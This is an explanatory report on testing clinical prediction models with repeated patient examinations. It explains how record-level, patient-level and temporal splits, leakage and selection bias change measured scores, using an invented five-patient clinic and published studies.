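# Testing clinical AI on repeated patient examinations: data splits, leakage and selection bias

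## What does a test set built from patient visits measure?

A clinical prediction model is software that uses information about a patient to estimate the probability that the patient has a disease or will develop one. These models range from regression equations with a few inputs to neural networks that take in whole scans or years of hospital records. Doctors use them to help decide who should have further tests or which operation to offer. Before a hospital relies on a model, someone has to check how good its estimates are, usually by running it on old records with known outcomes.

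Patient records usually hold more than one entry per person. Women return for mammograms every year or two, and an intensive care unit records the same patient's blood pressure hour after hour. In this report, an *examination* is one scan, test, admission or hour of monitoring, from one patient at one time, on which a model can make a prediction. Whoever builds a test set from such records has to divide the examinations between training and testing, choose which ones to score, and use later examinations to work out what was wrong with the patient at earlier ones. Each of these choices can raise or lower the measured performance without any change to the model.

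### Training, testing and the usual scores

Developers begin with a *training set*, a collection of examinations with known outcomes, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit those outcomes. Developers usually reserve a smaller set for choosing what the fitting doesn't determine, such as the size of a neural network. They use the *test set* last, and only to measure the finished model.

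*Data Set Terminology of Deep Learning in Medicine* (Walston, Seki and colleagues, 2024) explains that engineers call the middle set the "validation set", while medical researchers have long used "validation" for the final test. This causes confusion, so "tuning set" is a safer name for the middle set.

Most models give a probability, and a clinic that wants to act on it picks a threshold above which the model flags the examination. Five measures then come up constantly:

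- *Sensitivity* is the share of positive examinations that the model flags.
- *Specificity* is the share of negative examinations that it leaves unflagged.
- *Positive predictive value* is the share of flagged examinations that are in fact positive.
- *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen positive examination gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.
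- *Calibration* is the agreement between the estimated probabilities and what happens, so that of the examinations with an estimate of 10%, about one in ten should turn out positive.

Predictive value depends heavily on the share of positive examinations in the test set. Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. Among 1,000 examinations with 200 positives, it flags 160 positives and 80 negatives, so two-thirds of its flags are correct. Among 1,000 examinations with only 20 positives, it flags 16 positives and 98 negatives, so about one in seven of its flags is correct.

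A model can also have a high AUROC and very poor calibration. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, give the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its AUROC on 894 women was 0.91. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 leaves the AUROC at 0.91, because the order of the women does not change, but even a woman at extremely high risk then falls below the threshold for advanced surgery. Van Calster and colleagues also reject the idea that an AUROC above some value makes a model useful, because AUROC ignores the consequences of false positives and false negatives.

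### One score, one use

A test score estimates how well a model will perform on the examinations doctors will use it for, and the estimate is only as good as the test set's resemblance to those examinations. In *Targeted validation*, Sperrin, Riley and colleagues (2022) therefore argue that developers should first fix the intended use, meaning when the model will make predictions, in whom and for what purpose, and then choose the test data. Their example is T-MACS, which predicts heart attack in people who arrive at an emergency department with chest pain. If Hospital A in Manchester wants to use T-MACS, the relevant test is on a representative sample of its own patients, and Hospital B in London would need a separate test on its patients, even though the model is identical. On this view, a model can be validated only for a particular population and setting.

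When patients are examined repeatedly, a statement of the model's use must specify the patients, the *index time*, and the *prediction horizon*. The index time is the moment at which the model makes its prediction, so the inputs can include only information available by then. The prediction horizon is the period after the index time within which the outcome must occur to count as positive. "Predicts sepsis" is therefore incomplete. A complete statement would be "at each hour of a ward stay, predicts whether sepsis will begin in the next 12 hours".

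Lauritsen, Thiesson and colleagues (2021) showed how much the index time matters in *The Framing of machine learning risk prediction models*. They took one set of hospital data on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and posed the prediction problem in four ways, using the same five algorithms each time. The best AUROC was 0.906 when the index time was a fixed interval before the onset of sepsis. It was 0.756 when the model made predictions at regular intervals through the stay, 0.747 in a variant that restricted which moments counted, and 0.779 when the model made predictions on clinical demand. No ward could use the highest-scoring version, because doctors don't know the hour of onset in advance and so couldn't know when to run the model.

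### Thirteen examinations

An invented clinic examines its five patients, A to E, every June, and the model makes its prediction on the day of the examination. An examination is positive if the patient receives the diagnosis within 12 months. The recorded diagnosis is the *reference standard*, the evidence that decides the label. The developers split the data at 1 January 2024, and the records end on 31 December 2025.

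| Patient | Examination | Side of the cut | Next 12 months | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | June 2021 | before | no diagnosis | negative |
| A | June 2022 | before | no diagnosis | negative |
| A | June 2023 | before | diagnosis in November 2023 | positive |
| B | June 2022 | before | no diagnosis | negative |
| B | June 2023 | before | no diagnosis | negative |
| B | June 2024 | after | diagnosis in March 2025 | positive |
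| C | June 2023 | before | no diagnosis | negative |
| C | June 2024 | after | no diagnosis | negative |
| C | June 2025 | after | no diagnosis by the end of the data | unknown |
| D | June 2024 | after | no diagnosis | negative |
| D | June 2025 | after | diagnosis in September 2025 | positive |
| E | June 2024 | after | no diagnosis | negative |
| E | June 2025 | after | no diagnosis by the end of the data | unknown |

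Three examinations are positive, eight are negative and two have no label. The unlabelled ones are those of C and E in June 2025. Because the records stop six months later, they would not show a diagnosis made in March 2026. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) note in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* that, in general, the true outcome is unknown for anyone whose follow-up ends before the horizon does. D was also examined in June 2025 but was diagnosed within three months, so that examination is positive.

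The labels depend on the horizon. D's June 2024 examination is negative, although D received the diagnosis 15 months later. With a 24-month horizon, it would be positive, as would A's June 2022 examination and B's June 2023 examination. Six of the 13 examinations would then be positive, three negative and four unlabeled.

Six examinations fall before the cut and seven after it. B and C have examinations on both sides, so they are *returning patients*, while D and E are new. B's and C's examinations from June 2023 are in the training period, but nobody could yet have assigned their labels on 1 January 2024, because their 12 months ran until June 2024.

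### Which split fits which use

Hendel (2026), in *Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs*, bases the data split on how the model will be used. A model for new patients needs a test on patients who are absent from the training data, while a model for existing patients needs training data from before the prediction. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, similarly recommend holding out whichever unit will be new when the model is used, whether a record, a patient or a hospital.

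A *record-level split* assigns individual examinations to training or test at random. B's examinations of 2022 and 2024 might go to training and the one of 2023 to the test. The score then estimates performance on one more examination of people whose other examinations, including later ones, helped to fit the model, a situation that probably no clinic faces. Patients resemble themselves from year to year and often keep the same label, so a model that learns to recognize individuals can score well without having found any sign of disease. How much this raises the score varies a great deal between data sets. Repeating the split does not help. Baygin and colleagues note that many reshuffles can give reassuringly similar scores, since each one leaves the same people on both sides. A large number of records does not help either. If the claim is about new people, 600 short segments of brain-wave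 recording from 30 people are still only 30 independent units.

In a *patient-level split*, all of a patient's examinations go into either the training set or the test set. With A, C and E in training and B and D in the test, the score estimates performance on new patients from the same hospital and the same years. It does not measure change over time, because the training data include C's and E's examinations from 2024 while the test includes B's from 2022. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, argue that in a small data set any random split leaves too few patients to build the model and too few to test it. They would build the model on all the patients and estimate its performance by resampling, and they accept a single split mainly where the data set is very large or repeated fitting would take too much computation. With repeated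 examinations, the resampling has to draw whole patients so that no patient appears in both the training and test data.

A *temporal split* trains on examinations before a calendar date and tests on those after it. In the invented clinic, this puts six examinations in the training set and seven in the test set. The score estimates how a model frozen on 1 January 2024 would have done on the visits that followed. Collins and colleagues also object to this split when developers are still building the model, because the older data may no longer reflect current patients and care. Their objection is reasonable when the goal is to get the best model from limited data, but it matters less to a hospital that wants to know what would have happened if it had switched the model on at that date.

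Splitting examinations by date does not separate patients, because the same patient can have examinations on both sides of the cutoff. In two non-medical data sets that Hendel examined, 95% of hard drives and 75% of loans had records on both sides. B and C do too, and whether to keep such patients in the test set is disputed. Assigning each patient by the date of the first examination separates patients but not periods, because it would put all of B's and C's examinations in training, including those from 2024 and 2025. *When Copying Is Hard to Beat* (2026), a study of forecasting clinical assessments, describes the same problem with a patient first seen in 2016 who returns in 2021 and brings 2021 data into training. Its solution was to drop patients with records on both sides of a cutoff, which in the invented clinic would leave A for training and D and E for testing. A less strict version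 keeps the early examinations of B and C for training and drops only their later ones from the test.

Splitting the data by time as well as by patient can noticeably change the result. *Benchmarking Machine Learning Architectures for Antimicrobial Stewardship in Pediatric ICUs* (2026) compared two splits on the task of predicting a switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics. Neither split put the same patient in both the training and test sets. Logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.847 when the test patients were a random sample and 0.780 when they were the latest fifth to arrive. The ranking also changed, with LightGBM, a method based on decision trees, coming fifth of six models on the random split and second on the later patients.

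*External validation* tests the finished model, without refitting, at another institution to estimate whether it transfers there. Some guidelines also count later data from the same hospital as external, according to Walston and colleagues, which is a reason to state the place and dates. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* gives three reasons to expect a different score elsewhere: patient populations vary, measurement procedures vary, and both change over time. But a test at another institution is informative only if someone intends to use the model in a similar place. T-MACS was also tested in Australia and New Zealand, and Sperrin and colleagues consider that result of little value for a decision about British hospitals. They add that a hospital developing a model on its own patients, for its own patients, may not need external validation if the data set is large and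 the internal testing thorough.

### Leakage and selection bias

Even when the split looks right, leakage or selection bias can make a score misleading. *Leakage* is the use, in training or testing, of information that would not be available when the model is deployed. If the file for A's examination of June 2023 contained a biopsy referral from October 2023, the input would include part of the answer. *Selection bias*, which can occur without leakage, arises when the examinations in the test differ systematically from those in the clinic. Patients C, D and E all came in June 2025, but only D has a label, which is positive. A test that scores only labelled examinations would count one positive visit for that month and omit C and E, who may both be healthy.

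*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), a checklist for judging studies of prediction models, treats leakage and selection bias separately. It has one question about leakage between training and test data and another about whether the inclusions and exclusions left a representative data set. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), who traced leakage through 294 papers in 17 fields in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, instead count an unrepresentative test set as a form of leakage because it also inflates scores. Their example is a study of autism that left out the borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose. Separating the two terms is more practical for repeated examinations because the remedies differ. Developers address leakage by taking information away from the model, but to address selection bias they usually have to add examinations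 to the test set or weight them differently.

The two remedies can conflict. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), the reporting guideline for prediction models, calls for test data that share no participants with the training data and that represent the people in whom doctors will use the model. In a clinic where most visitors are returning patients, it is hard for a test set to meet both conditions. Kapoor and Narayanan treat shared patients as leakage unless the claim concerns a population with the same dependence. A clinic that will go on examining B and C every June, and has their earlier records to train on, can make such a claim, but a hospital that buys the finished model for its own patients cannot.

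## How much does the score rise when the same patients are in training and test data?

A record-level split can leave a score almost unchanged or raise accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. The rise depends mostly on how easily the model can tell patients apart and how much that helps it predict the label.

### Recognizing the patient instead of the disease

Two examinations of one person share features unrelated to disease, such as the shape of the skull or the pitch of the voice, and often come from the same machine. During training, a model can use any feature that improves its fit to the labels. Suppose patient C has an unusually shaped skull and no disease. The model can fit C's scan by treating that skull shape as a sign of health. C's next scan, in the test set, shows the same skull and probably has the same label, so the model classifies it correctly. The model doesn't need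 a name or patient number to do this, but the association it learned doesn't help it classify a new patient with a different skull. Researchers call this effect *identity confounding*.

A short calculation gives the size of the effect when the data contain no sign of disease at all. Suppose half of the examinations are positive, and a share *p* of the test examinations come from patients who also have examinations in training. If the model recognizes all these patients and repeats their labels, it is right every time. On the remaining share, 1 − *p*, it can only guess, and it is right half the time. The expected accuracy is therefore

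*p* + (1 − *p*)/2

With *p* = 0.8 this gives 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.90, for a model that has learned nothing about the disease.

With a record-level split, *p* is large even when each patient has only two or three examinations. If a random fifth of the examinations goes to the test set, a test examination has no companion in training only when all of that patient's other examinations are also in the test set. With two examinations per patient, this happens one time in five, so *p* is 0.8. With three, it happens one time in 25, so *p* is 0.96 and the expected accuracy is 0.98.

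The calculation assumes that a patient's label never changes. If the test label matches the training label only a share *s* of the time, the accuracy becomes *ps* + (1 − *p*)/2. With *p* = 0.8 and *s* = 0.75, it falls to 0.70, and with *s* = 0.5, recognizing the patient does not help. Recognition also adds less when the model can detect real signs of disease. If the model is right about a share *a* of unfamiliar patients, perfect recognition adds *p*(1 − *a*) to its accuracy. For *p* = 0.8, that is 0.40 when *a* is 0.5 but only 0.08 when *a* is 0.9.

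Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, tested the no-signal case on real images. They took MRI scans of 200 people, randomly labelled each person as healthy or as having Alzheimer's disease, and trained three neural networks on single slices, the flat images that make up a three-dimensional scan. When they split the data by person, the networks scored 49% to 53%, about what chance would give. When they split the slices at random, so that slices of the same brain were in both the training and test data, the networks scored 94% to 96%.

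### Near-perfect scores in brain imaging

The problem first became widely known through research on Alzheimer's disease, where many papers in the late 2010s reported accuracies close to 100%. In *Alzheimer's Disease Brain MRI Classification* (2019), Fung, Guan and colleagues used ADNI, a large public collection of scans, and fell well short of the published results when they split the data by person. *Convolutional Neural Networks for Classification of Alzheimer's Disease* (2019) grouped published studies by whether their methods involved leakage, and several with clear leakage had accuracies of 95% or more. The same research group ran its own comparison on 336 patients and 330 healthy people, and accuracy was 79% with a split by person and 100% with a split by slice, as cited by Yagis and colleagues.

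In the main experiments of Yagis and colleagues, which used real diagnoses, splitting the data by slice instead of by person raised accuracy by 25 to 55 percentage points, depending on the data set and the network. For Alzheimer's disease in 200 people from the OASIS collection, the networks scored 66% to 69% on new people and 94% to 99% with a split by slice. For early Parkinson's disease in another 200 people, they scored 47% to 48% on new people, no better than guessing, and 94% to 96% with a split by slice. Splitting by slice gave similar scores for both diseases, even though the networks could not detect Parkinson's in new people, so a score of 96% from such a split is almost no evidence that a network can detect disease.

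The gap was wider on small data sets. On random subsets of 34 people from OASIS, accuracy on new people fell to between 54% and 57%, while the slice-level score rose to about 99%. These networks overfitted badly, and most classified their training slices perfectly, so a model that overfitted less would probably have shown a smaller gap.

In *3D MRI-Based Alzheimer's Disease Classification Using Multi-Modal 3D CNN* (2026), a network scored 99.19% on a popular set of brain slices with a split by slice, and 79.25% (42 of 53 people) with a split by person. A systematic review, *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer's Disease*, found that about 31% of the studies it covered cut scans into slices or patches, and few of these reported keeping each person's images out of either the training or the test data.

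Neighbouring slices from a single examination look nearly the same, so the brain imaging figures are close to the worst case. The score should usually rise less when the visits are a year apart.

### Repeated trials and voice recordings

Karbalaie, Abtahi and Häger (2026), in *Participant-Aware Model Validation for Repeated-Measures Data*, studied 72 people six months to two years after knee ligament surgery. Each person hopped sideways on one leg while cameras and force plates recorded the movement, completing 5 to 10 valid trials (623 in total). The task was to predict from a trial whether the person was afraid of another injury. Each person's label came from one questionnaire answer, so it was the same for all their trials.

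The researchers tested ten algorithms by *cross-validation*, which divides the data into parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the others. For the record-level version they divided the trials at random into ten parts, and for the patient-level version they tested on one person at a time, after training on the others. The table gives the accuracy of six of the algorithms.

| Algorithm | Record-level | Patient-level |
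|---|---|---|
| k-nearest neighbours | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Extra trees | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Random forest | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Logistic regression | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.70 | 0.63 |

The score rises by 22 to 25 points for k-nearest neighbours and extra trees but by only 6 or 7 for the two linear methods. K-nearest neighbours stores the training trials and gives a new trial the most common label among the stored trials most similar to it. If the same person's other hops are in the training data, they are likely to be the closest matches. Extra trees and random forest combine many decision trees, which can isolate small regions of the data that hold one person's trials. The linear methods, logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis, draw one straight boundary through all the data, so they are much less able to treat individuals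 separately.

Having the same patients in training and test data also affects the choice of model. Across all ten algorithms, the record-level scores ranged from 0.70 to 0.91, but the patient-level scores ranged only from 0.63 to 0.69. Accuracy varied so much between individual people (a standard deviation of about 0.3) that the patient-level differences are too small to rank the algorithms reliably. A developer who chose by the record-level score would largely be choosing the algorithm that was best at recognizing people.

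Even the patient-level scores may be slightly high, because the labels of people in the test set may have influenced which features the model used. Karbalaie and colleagues chose the ten movement features once, before any cross-validation, by ranking them on pooled data with the labels. They argue, reasonably, that this cannot bias the comparison between splits, since every split used the same features.

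Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026), in *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, measured how much that kind of selection can inflate the score, using blood samples from 59 people, each sampled once. Choosing 50 gene-activity measurements with everyone's labels gave an AUROC of 0.998, while using only the training labels gave 0.711.

Their audit also covered two sets of repeated voice recordings from research on Parkinson's disease. The smaller set has 195 recordings from 32 people, 24 of whom had the disease. On this set, a linear model had an AUROC of 0.892 with a record-level split and 0.780 with a patient-level split. Those two tests also differed in the number of folds and in how they weighted the two classes, so Datta and Miranda Soberanis repeated the comparison and changed only the grouping. The patient-level AUROC then fell to 0.693, which was 0.200 below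 the record-level AUROC (95% confidence interval 0.087 to 0.330). When they averaged the scores of the separate folds instead of pooling the predictions, the difference was 0.175 and its confidence interval just included zero. Both estimates are imprecise because the data include only eight healthy people, but both show a higher score with the record-level split.

So a linear model can still score higher when the same patients are in the training and test data. The voice data had 22 features for 32 people, while the hop data had ten features for 72, which probably made it easier for the linear voice model to identify individuals.

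The larger set has 5,875 recordings from 42 people with Parkinson's disease, about 140 each, and the task was to estimate a severity score. Datta and Miranda Soberanis used R², the share of the variation in severity that the model explains. A model that always guesses the average has an R² of 0, and a worse one has a negative value. The R² was 0.105 with a record-level split and −0.037 with a patient-level split, so on new patients the model was no better than a constant guess. It relied mainly on the patient's age. Age barely changes over a few months and largely identifies a person among only 42, so the model could link each training patient's age to their severity and use that link when the same patients were in the test data.

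### Overlapping signal, same recording, same person

When someone cuts long recordings into short pieces, a random split puts related pieces in both the training and test data. Two pieces may share some of the same measurements, come from the same recording without overlapping, or come from different recordings of the same person. *Repeated-Measure Leakage, Distribution Shift, and Reliability under Partial Observation* (Subramanian, 2026) separated these cases using 306 recordings of 165 people, some with Parkinson's disease and some healthy, who walked with force sensors under their feet. A model used 1.28 seconds of signal to forecast a 0.32-second stretch that began shortly afterwards. The model was not predicting a diagnosis, so having seen related pieces in training could help only because a person's steps resemble each other.

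The table shows the forecasting error relative to the variation in the signal, so lower is better. In the middle column, the training and test pieces came from the same recordings but shared no measurements.

| Model | Random pieces | No overlapping signal | Unseen patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU (a recurrent neural network) | 0.1227 | 0.1393 | 0.1961 |
| Transformer | 0.1442 | 0.1598 | 0.1763 |
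| Simple neural network | 0.1460 | 0.1572 | 0.1755 |
| Ridge regression (linear) | 0.2170 | 0.2250 | 0.2458 |

For the GRU, overlapping signal explains less than a quarter of the difference between the easiest test and the hardest, so leaving a gap between pieces of the same recording would remove only a small part of the problem. The ranking also changed, as the GRU had the lowest error on random pieces but the highest of the three neural networks on unseen patients.

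Subramanian then tested the models on the 54 people who had at least two recordings, using a test recording that was entirely absent from training. When another recording of the same person was in the training data, the GRU's error fell from 0.2177 to 0.1556, and the errors of the transformer and the simple neural network fell by about 0.02 each. This comparison is the closest of all to a patient returning for another examination, and it shows that training on one recording of a person can improve predictions on another.

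As a control, Subramanian used a rule that repeats the last observed value and learns nothing from any patient. Its error was almost the same in all three columns of the table, so harder test data does not explain the differences between the columns.

It is less clear that the networks were identifying people. In the GRU's internal representation, the nearest match from a different recording belonged to the same person 21% of the time, against less than 1% by chance. But the rule that learns nothing reached 14%, and a test with people as the unit of analysis found no significant effect. Subramanian concludes only that the models benefit from earlier data on the same patient. That benefit could come from the person's gait or from the recording conditions, which can't be separated in these data. A clinic that will keep seeing the same people might want the benefit.

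### What makes the rise large or small

*Quantifying the Optimism of Naive Cross-Validation for Binary Outcome Prediction* used simulated patients, each with repeated measurements and a single yes-or-no outcome. It covered 162 conditions with 20 to 150 patients each, and simulated 500 data sets per condition. Record-level cross-validation raised the AUROC by 0.039 to 0.204. The rise was larger when more of the variation in the measurements was between patients rather than within them, when a patient's successive measurements were more alike, when there were fewer patients, and when the outcome was rarer. The model was a penalized logistic regression, so the simulation does not show how much the AUROC would rise with a more flexible model.

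Data on 101 extremely premature infants fit this pattern. The model used daily oxygen measurements to predict an eye disease. The rise in score was 0.078 for the severe form, which 15 infants had, and 0.031 for any form, which 48 had. In the simulation, the average difference in AUROC between patient-level cross-validation with ten parts and leaving out one patient at a time was 0.002, so the ten-part method, which takes less computation, is good enough.

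Yuval and Rosset (2025), in *Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Classification Models*, derive an expression for the gap between the ordinary cross-validated score and the expected performance on new data when observations are correlated. They estimate this gap from the data and use it to correct the score. A patient-level split needs no such estimate and is simpler whenever the records identify the patient.

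Training and test data have to resemble each other closely for the score to rise much. In *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024) predicted age, reasoning ability and attention problems from patterns of brain activity. Putting members of the same family in both training and test data raised the correlation between predicted and true values by at most 0.02. Even in a sample of only twins, it rose by just 0.02 to 0.04.

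*How often the label stays the same.* *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG* (Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues, 2024) compared two tasks on EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. One was to distinguish 49 people with Alzheimer's disease from 49 people who had memory complaints but no measurable impairment. Each recording was cut into two-second segments, and all of a person's segments had the same label. Accuracy was 99.8% when segments from the same person were in both the training and test data, and 53.0% when the model was tested on new people.

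The other task was to find the segments that contained an epileptic seizure in recordings from 14 patients. The researchers selected equal amounts of seizure and seizure-free recording for each patient, so knowing whose segment it was did not reveal the label. Accuracy still fell from 79.1% with the same patients in training and test data to 65.1% on new patients. Brookshire and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned what a seizure looks like in each patient, or trained on other segments of the same seizure. The two tasks used different networks and prepared the data differently, so whether the label varies within a patient may not explain the whole difference between the 47-point rise in the first task and the 14-point rise in this one. In their survey of 63 EEG studies, only 17 had clearly avoided putting the same person in both training and test data.

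Photographs of a person's two eyes also often have different labels. Ullah, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition*, point out that both eyes share the camera, lighting, pigmentation and effects of age and blood pressure. Yet when they tested models trained on each split on the same eyes, splitting by photograph instead of by patient raised the AUROC, averaged over the diseases, by only 1.2 percentage points. On average across seven disease categories, 43.6% of the patients with a disease had it in only one eye, so the label of one eye was a poor guide to the other. The models also had little room to improve, because their average AUROC on new patients was already about 0.9.

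The weaker the model is when tested correctly, the more duplicated patients raise its score, as the no-signal calculation suggests. Rosenblatt and colleagues also duplicated a fifth of the participants in a data set of several hundred people, as might happen when someone enters repeated scans under separate identifiers. For attention problems, where the correct analysis found nothing (a correlation of 0.01), the correlation rose by 0.28. For reasoning ability it rose by 0.14 from 0.30, and for age by only 0.04 from 0.80. The effect is therefore largest when a researcher is trying to find out whether there is any signal.

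Leakage can raise the score only slightly when few test notes come from patients who are also in the training data. *Using Natural Language Processing to Identify Adverse Drug Events* (Katz, Dhankar and colleagues, 2026) tested models that flag doctors' notes describing harm from a medicine. The data were 1,085 notes on 998 patients, split at random. Of the 217 test notes, 18 came from patients who also had notes in training, so *p* was about 0.08. In balanced data without signal, even a model that labeled all the overlapping patients' notes correctly by recognizing the patients would raise the expected accuracy only from 0.50 to 0.54. Recognizing a patient would also have been a poor guide to the label, since harm from a medicine at one visit does not imply harm at the next. Only two patients had positive notes in both the training and test data.

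Katz and colleagues removed the 18 notes and scored nine approaches again. The F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, rose by 0.5 to 2.0 percentage points, and the AUROC changed by between −0.001 and +0.016. If the overlap had inflated the scores, they should have fallen. The largest AUROC change was in a language model that had not been trained on any of the notes, so it could not have recognized a patient. The small changes therefore probably reflect which notes happened to drop out, although removing only 18 notes could easily miss a small leak.

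## Should returning patients stay in a test set from a later period?

Splitting the data by date puts some patients in both the training and test sets, as it does B and C in the invented clinic. The developers can keep these patients' later visits in the test set, drop those visits and test only on D and E, or keep the visits and delete B's and C's earlier examinations from the training data.

Researchers have used all of these approaches. *Generating Counterfactual Patient Timelines from Real-World Data* (2026) trained a model on data up to December 2022 and applied it to COVID-19 admissions from 2023, whether or not the patient had earlier records in the training data. *Deep-Learning Analysis of Peripheral Blood Smear for Prediction of Acute Inflammatory States* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) dropped the later examinations of returning patients, as one team did with readmitted patients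 when developing an end-of-life model. *Predicting Inpatient Discharge Prioritization With Electronic Health Records* (Avati, Pfohl and colleagues, 2018) deleted the test patients from the training data of a model that predicts who will leave hospital within 24 hours.

### The case for testing only on unseen patients

Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) argued in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* that the test data should relate to the training data in the same way as the clinic's future data will. If the model will diagnose new patients, no test patient may appear in the training data, because the model could otherwise recognize the person instead of the disease.

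Their first evidence came from real sensor data. Thirty people carried a smartphone while they sat, stood, lay down, walked and climbed stairs, and a random forest classified the activity. With a record-level split, its error was about 2% regardless of how many people were in the data. With a patient-level split, the error fell from 27% with two people to between 7% and 9% with thirty.

Saeb and colleagues also simulated data in which they knew the right answer. Each measurement was a sum,

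*y* = *aβ* + *bu* + *cv* + *dε*

where *β* is 1 for a patient and −1 for a healthy person, *u* is an offset that stays the same in all of one person's recordings, *v* changes from one recording to the next, and *ε* is noise common to the population. After training, they measured the true error on ten further simulated people. The patient-level error was close to it, and the record-level error was far too low. The gap narrowed as the number of people grew from 4 to 32, because individuals became harder to pick out, but it did not close.

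A review of 62 studies that made clinical predictions from phones and wearable sensors found that 28 used record-level splits. The median error was 5.6% in those studies and 13.0% in the ones that tested on unseen people. The studies addressed different problems, so the split may not explain the whole difference.

None of these studies split their data by time, but the concern still applies, because a temporal split leaves a returning patient's constant offset *u* in both the training and test sets. This matters most when the label is constant too. Jang and colleagues trained a model to recognize several conditions, including diabetes, from images of blood cells, and counted a patient as diabetic if the hospital had recorded the diagnosis in the preceding year. Someone with diabetes in 2024 will nearly always still have it in late 2025, so a model could classify that patient correctly by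 recognizing their blood cells, even though the diagnosis is already in their file. If the purpose is to detect disease in people whose status is unknown, or if another hospital is going to use the model, a score that includes such patients is too high.

### The case for keeping them

*Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017) contains three separate views of the question. Max Little and Gaël Varoquaux, who had reviewed the paper by Saeb and colleagues, wrote one each, and Saeb and colleagues replied.

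Little instead assumes that each person's measurements cluster around that person's own typical values but are otherwise independent of each other. Randomly dividing the records then gives training and test data the same distribution, which the basic theory of cross-validation requires. Dividing by patient does not, because the clusters of the people in the test set are missing from the training data. The model may then do badly only because removing those people also removed part of the pattern it needed to learn. In a set of voice recordings from Parkinson's disease research, one measurement had a significantly different distribution in each person than in the remaining people, while successive recordings of the same person were almost uncorrelated.

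Little also argues that a patient-level split measures only one confounder. If all the healthy people in a data set are younger than the sick ones, a model can learn to detect age and still score well on unseen people. Readers may then trust the result because the split was the recommended one. Little advises running both splits, treating a large difference as a warning, and then finding and removing the confounder.

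The mathematical argument is sound if the aim is to predict one more recording from the same pool of people. But a diagnostic model's next patient comes from outside that pool, so the model will face the mismatch that concerns Little. The point about lost information is stronger for small data sets, where a final model trained on everybody should do somewhat better than the patient-level test suggests.

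Varoquaux agrees with the original authors about diagnosis but treats prognosis separately. When the next patient is new, the quantity to estimate is the expected error averaged over patients, so all of a person's data must be on one side of the split. When the model follows a patient whose earlier data it has, the quantity is the expected error given that patient, so the patient's records belong on both sides, with the later ones in the test set.

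In their reply, Saeb and colleagues accept this. They write that using a known patient's earlier data is mandatory for predicting whether that patient will develop a disease. A random split of records is still wrong, because it lets the model learn from the patient's later records. They also concede that a patient-level split is not strict enough, since developers who keep adjusting a model after seeing its test results end up fitting it to the test set. They still object to record-level splits for diagnosis, arguing that in a small cohort such a split would let a model diagnose Parkinson's disease from the length of the nose.

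So nobody in the exchange objects to returning patients as such. If a hospital will train on its patients' records and keep treating the same people, a fair test includes them. Earlier data on a patient can legitimately improve predictions, as Subramanian's walking recordings suggested. The model also usually has more data on returning patients than on new ones. The discharge model of Avati and colleagues used diagnoses, drugs and laboratory results from the previous six months, and a patient who has never been to the hospital has little or no such data. A test on new patients alone would mostly measure how the model performs without a patient history.

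### When does an earlier record of the same patient raise the score?

Both positions depend on how much a model gains from having the patient in its training data when that data comes only from the past, and this gain can be measured. Hendel has the most direct evidence, based on hourly intensive care records from 40,336 stays.

Hendel first measured how recognizable the patients are, with an *identity audit*. A classifier decides whether two records come from the same patient. Each same-patient pair has a matching pair in which the later record comes from a different patient at the same hour of the stay, so the classifier can't rely on timing. It is tested on patients it was not trained on. If nothing in the records were specific to a person, its AUROC would be 0.5.

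It was 0.916 on the measured values combined with counts of how often staff had taken each measurement in the last six hours. The counts alone gave 0.879 and the measured values alone 0.850, so the pattern of care is at least as useful as physiology for identifying a patient. *Carrying forward*, a common way to fill gaps by repeating the last measured value until a new one arrives, raised the figure to 0.993. The same number then appears in many of a patient's hours, so two records that share several such numbers almost certainly come from the same patient. Differences between kinds of patient accounted for part of the 0.916, since it fell to 0.790 when the other patient in each pair was similar. With carrying forward, the figure fell only to 0.977.

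Hendel then trained models to predict whether sepsis would begin within 12 hours. One version's training data included some of the test patients' other hours, picked at random, and the other version's included no hours from those patients. Both versions had training sets of the same size and were scored on the same test hours.

| How gaps were filled | Identity AUROC | Sepsis AUROC, shared patients | Sepsis AUROC, patients held out |
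|---|---|---|---|
| Last value carried forward | 0.993 | 0.887 | 0.740 |
| Carried forward for up to 6 hours | 0.946 | 0.816 | 0.706 |
| Estimated by regression | 0.978 | 0.808 | 0.734 |
| Left as measured | 0.916 | 0.724 | 0.694 |

Carrying forward appears to improve the AUROC over the raw values by 0.163 when the training and test sets share patients, but by only 0.046 when patients are held out. A developer who compared methods on shared patients would also choose it over regression, by a margin of 0.079, although the two perform almost equally on new patients. Hendel found the same exaggeration in a second intensive care data set with death in hospital as the outcome, where the benefit was 0.150 with shared patients and 0.068 without. However, the audit does not predict the size of the inflation, since regression made patients more recognizable than six hours of carrying forward did,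 yet its score rose less.

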